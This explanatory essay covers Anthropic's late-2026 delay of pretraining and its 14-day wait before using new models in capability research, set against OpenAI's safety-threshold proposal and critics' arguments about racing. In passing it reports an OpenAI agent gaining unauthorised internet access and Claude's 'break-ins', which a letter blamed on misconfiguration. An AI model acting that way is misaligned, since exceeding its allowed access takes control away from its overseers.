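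Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic moved pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest. The company says no accident prompted the delay. It wants the time to better protect the models' weights and improve their alignment. Amodei says he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the progress by January.

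More than 100 of Anthropic's technical staff, including several of the most senior leads, are moving from capabilities work to safety and security, after dozens moved in earlier months. Their projects include building highly restricted computing clusters for sensitive models and replacing outside software with Anthropic's own, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Constantin reports that Anthropic is also withholding its newest frontier models from the general public while it works on better classifiers to catch misuse, which has delayed some launches.

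Smaller-scale research continues. Amodei acknowledges in a footnote that this will let Anthropic make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

| Company | What it held back | For how long | Stated reason | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Reinforcement learning for its latest models, and its largest planned run | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | The Hugging Face breach and early test results for Astra | Smaller runs and evaluations |
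| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Until 1 October | An agent's unauthorised internet access | Product releases |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next generation of models | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment, with no incident | Smaller-scale research |

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, six weeks would be nearly half its lead. He estimates that American models lead Chinese ones by at most six to twelve months in most cases, and six weeks would be 12% to 23% of that. The loss should be smaller, since continuing research recovers part of it. Anthropic can presumably also use some of the idle computing power for customers or experiments.

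Investors did not seem alarmed by the delay. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading has many causes, so the rise is weak evidence about the delay's eventual cost, but it does make it harder to argue that the announcement helped competitors.

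The public also has only Amodei's word that Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start in November. METR's team inside the company may be able to check this, and outside confirmation would make the example more convincing to sceptical rivals.

The delay goes beyond anything Anthropic had promised. Its remaining promise to delay applies mainly when it clearly leads in automating AI research, and Amodei describes a closer race. He rejects a general pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He presents the delay and Anthropic's other measures as first steps towards voluntarily following the law he would like Congress to pass, so the example is aimed at legislators as well as competitors.

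### The 14-day wait

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and says the wait may get longer. The law he proposes would require 60 to 90 days.

The limit is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance. If each new model immediately speeds up work on the next, a developer may have several generations in use before anyone has properly examined the first. Waiting gives researchers some time to study a model before it helps produce its successor.

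A fixed wait lengthens the development cycle by a larger percentage as development gets faster. Suppose, for illustration, that building each generation takes 120 days and requires help from the one before. A 14-day wait then lengthens the cycle by 12%, and a 60-day wait lengthens it by 50%. If AI cut the building time to 30 days, the same waits would lengthen the cycle by 47% and 200%. However fast the work became, a 60-day wait would allow at most six generations a year, and a 90-day wait at most four.

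A 14-day wait would allow 26, which is hardly a limit. A developer could also keep working with its previous model during the wait, so all these figures overstate the effect. The two weeks are useful mainly as time for study.

Amodei concedes that 14 days is much shorter than what he wants in law, which is at least 60 days. Under its policy since February, Anthropic has likewise recommended more for the whole industry than it will do alone.

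### OpenAI's answer on the same day

A few hours after Amodei's essay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*), OpenAI's Altman and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, the proposal for shared safety thresholds. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow.

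The essay *People must remain in control of the future* suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and tying the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the essay does not say who would check that companies comply or what would happen to one that didn't. In a commentary with the same title as the essay, Stephen Downes (2026), who writes about technology and learning, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

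The timing resembles the September exchange over embedded evaluators, when Altman answered Amodei within hours, but this time it is weaker evidence of influence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed using perplexity the week before, and Altman had called for shared standards at the UN Security Council in September. Amodei's essay may have affected the day OpenAI published, but OpenAI had clearly been working on the idea already. OpenAI cited its September pause as proof of its own restraint, saying it came "at a real competitive cost".

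OpenAI did not announce a new delay in the essay, and the first days of press coverage do not mention one by any other rival. On 29 November, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. The next day, Amodei asked Congress to slow self-improvement. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposed law has had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

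Five days is too short a time to tell whether Anthropic's delay will influence anyone. A rival in the middle of a training run has little reason to abandon it, and one with a run planned for the spring doesn't have to decide yet. The most informative evidence would be another developer postponing a run without having had an accident and before any law required it. A delay after another breach would be much harder to credit to Anthropic, as OpenAI's two pauses show.

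### Whether safety leadership requires the lead

The main objection to the race to the top is that it pressures Anthropic's rivals to go faster. Anthropic's influence is supposed to depend on being near the front, and a company can stay there only by building more capable models as fast as its rivals do. Amodei admits there is "a real tension" here and says Anthropic has navigated it imperfectly for six years and made many mistakes, but he thinks its record vindicates the strategy overall.

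Anthropic has given different answers about how much a company's influence depends on its position in the race. After the White House accord in September, the company said that "you can't do safety from second place", which critics have held against it. In October, Amodei called the forces behind the race to the top "hugely more effective" for a company at the frontier. In a footnote to his November essay, he wrote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, but "it just doesn't work quite as powerfully".

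The footnote weakens the case for racing to stay first. If a company in second place keeps most of its influence, it could let another company lead and still show that a safeguard is affordable. Amodei could reply that a company that deliberately falls to second may find it hard to stay there, since researchers and investors tend to favor the leader.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) uses this admission to argue that Anthropic is running two races at once, one to superintelligence and one to the top on safety, and drawing other companies into both. He thinks Anthropic's "top" is still far from adequate, so better safety practices do little to make up for a faster race, especially when a company could promote them from second or joint first place.

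This stems from a disagreement about what kind of problem AI poses. Mowshowitz reads Amodei as believing that competent engineering and moderate caution can make the risks acceptably small. If that is right, spreading good practice through the industry is very valuable. But if the most capable systems need safety methods that nobody has invented yet, copying the best current practice helps much less, and the time lost to a faster race matters more.

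Mowshowitz also has a smaller worry about Amodei's account of recruitment. Candidates may tell Anthropic they care about one of its safety practices because they think it will help them get the job. When they repeat this to the companies they turned down, those companies overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. He thinks the results are usually good anyway. But the stories Amodei hears from successful candidates are a biased sample of why people choose employers, which matters when judging Anthropic's influence.

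### The exchange between Calvin and Amodei

Amodei gave his fullest defence of Anthropic's record in October, in answer to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. Their argument began with a leaked draft of a federal AI bill by Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates complained the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic agreed to revise it. Calvin was not satisfied with the company's response and listed nine things he found hard to reconcile with its call for a slower pace.

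Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Four items concerned speed. Anthropic had set up a team to design its own chips, made deals for $500 billion of computing power, and was spending heavily on using AI to accelerate its research, with Claude "leading" 26% of its AI development tasks. Two concerned its policies, including the dropped pause commitment. The other three were the remark about second place, the draft bill, and a letter to Congress, later walked back, in which Anthropic blamed Claude's break-ins on a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals.

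Amodei replied on 21 October with nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. The clearest is the delay of its Mythos-class models. Anthropic had them in February 2026 but let only a small group of partners working on cyber defence use them until June, when stronger safeguards against cyberattacks were ready for a general release. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei thinks the delay probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months.

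He also mentioned biological safeguards so strict that rivals use them as a selling point against Claude, and Anthropic's refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control. He also listed the company's support for SB 53 and export controls, a dispute with the US Department of War, and the donation of 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund.

Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions involved large sacrifices, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. The decisions are good evidence that the company will sometimes give up money or time, but weaker evidence for the race to the top, because a company can make a real sacrifice that nobody copies. The Mythos delay, for example, was longer than either of OpenAI's pauses and came first, but Amodei did not say that any rival had held back a model because of it. By October, according to Anthropic, the Chinese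 model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws.

Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the remark and the bill better, and he defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility. He dismissed the four items about speed as ordinary business that predated his call for a slowdown. This last reply is a fair answer to a charge of hypocrisy, but it doesn't address the objection that Anthropic accelerates the race, because a frontier developer's ordinary business speeds it up.

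### The statement from the Center for AI Safety

A broader attack came on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). It accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment. Signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. By 24 November, the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatories.

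The number of signatures shows how much Anthropic's reputation for caution had suffered, but it is a poor guide to what the company should do differently. Some signatories were safety researchers and others wanted AI to develop faster, so they probably wanted different remedies. The statement's complaint about racing is a harsher version of the acceleration objection.

Amodei's essay, published twelve days later, addresses the same complaint, whether or not he meant it as a reply. He defends Anthropic's record and cites the training delay and the 14-day wait as evidence of good faith, but he does not offer to give up the company's place among the leading AI developers.

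### Subtracting the acceleration

Anthropic's strategy makes the world safer only if the safeguards it spreads remove more risk than it adds by taking part in the race. Faster progress adds risk by leaving less time for researchers to work on safety, governments to pass laws, and society to prepare. A company could therefore strongly influence its competitors by example and still do harm overall.

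Some invented numbers show why the footnote about second place matters. Suppose that when Anthropic leads, its example lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points, but it also speeds up the race, which raises that chance by 1.5 points. Suppose also that in second place it would speed up the race only half as much.

| Effect on the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points | Leading | Second, keeping 80% of its influence | Second, keeping 50% of its influence |
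|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction from copied safeguards | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Increase from a faster race | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Net reduction | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

With these figures, second place is better than first if Anthropic keeps 80% of its influence there, but worse if it keeps only half. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so Amodei and Mowshowitz can agree on the facts in the footnote and still disagree about what Anthropic should do.

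The best available figure for acceleration comes from METR. According to ABC News, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers thought help from AI was a large part of the reason. But this estimate doesn't measure how much Anthropic's existence speeds up other developers, which is what the objection is about. Google DeepMind says that self-improvement is speeding up its work too, and it might have reached that point just as soon without competition from Anthropic.

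Anthropic may also speed up other developers. Each strong Claude model gives rivals a reason to hurry, and Anthropic redacted METR's most informative evidence because it might help other developers go faster. But chips and skilled researchers are scarce, so if Anthropic had never existed, other companies would have hired many of the same people and bought much of the same computing power. Some of what looks like acceleration is probably work that would have happened elsewhere.

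Anyone who believes that Anthropic's example changed what OpenAI and Google DeepMind do about safety should expect its products to have changed their pace too. If they would have raced just as hard without Anthropic, they might also have written safety frameworks without it. Anthropic's defenders can reply that speed makes money and safeguards often cost money, so a rival is more likely to have needed an example for the safeguards. That argument is strongest for expensive practices such as delaying a model, but those are also the practices with the least evidence that anyone has followed Anthropic.
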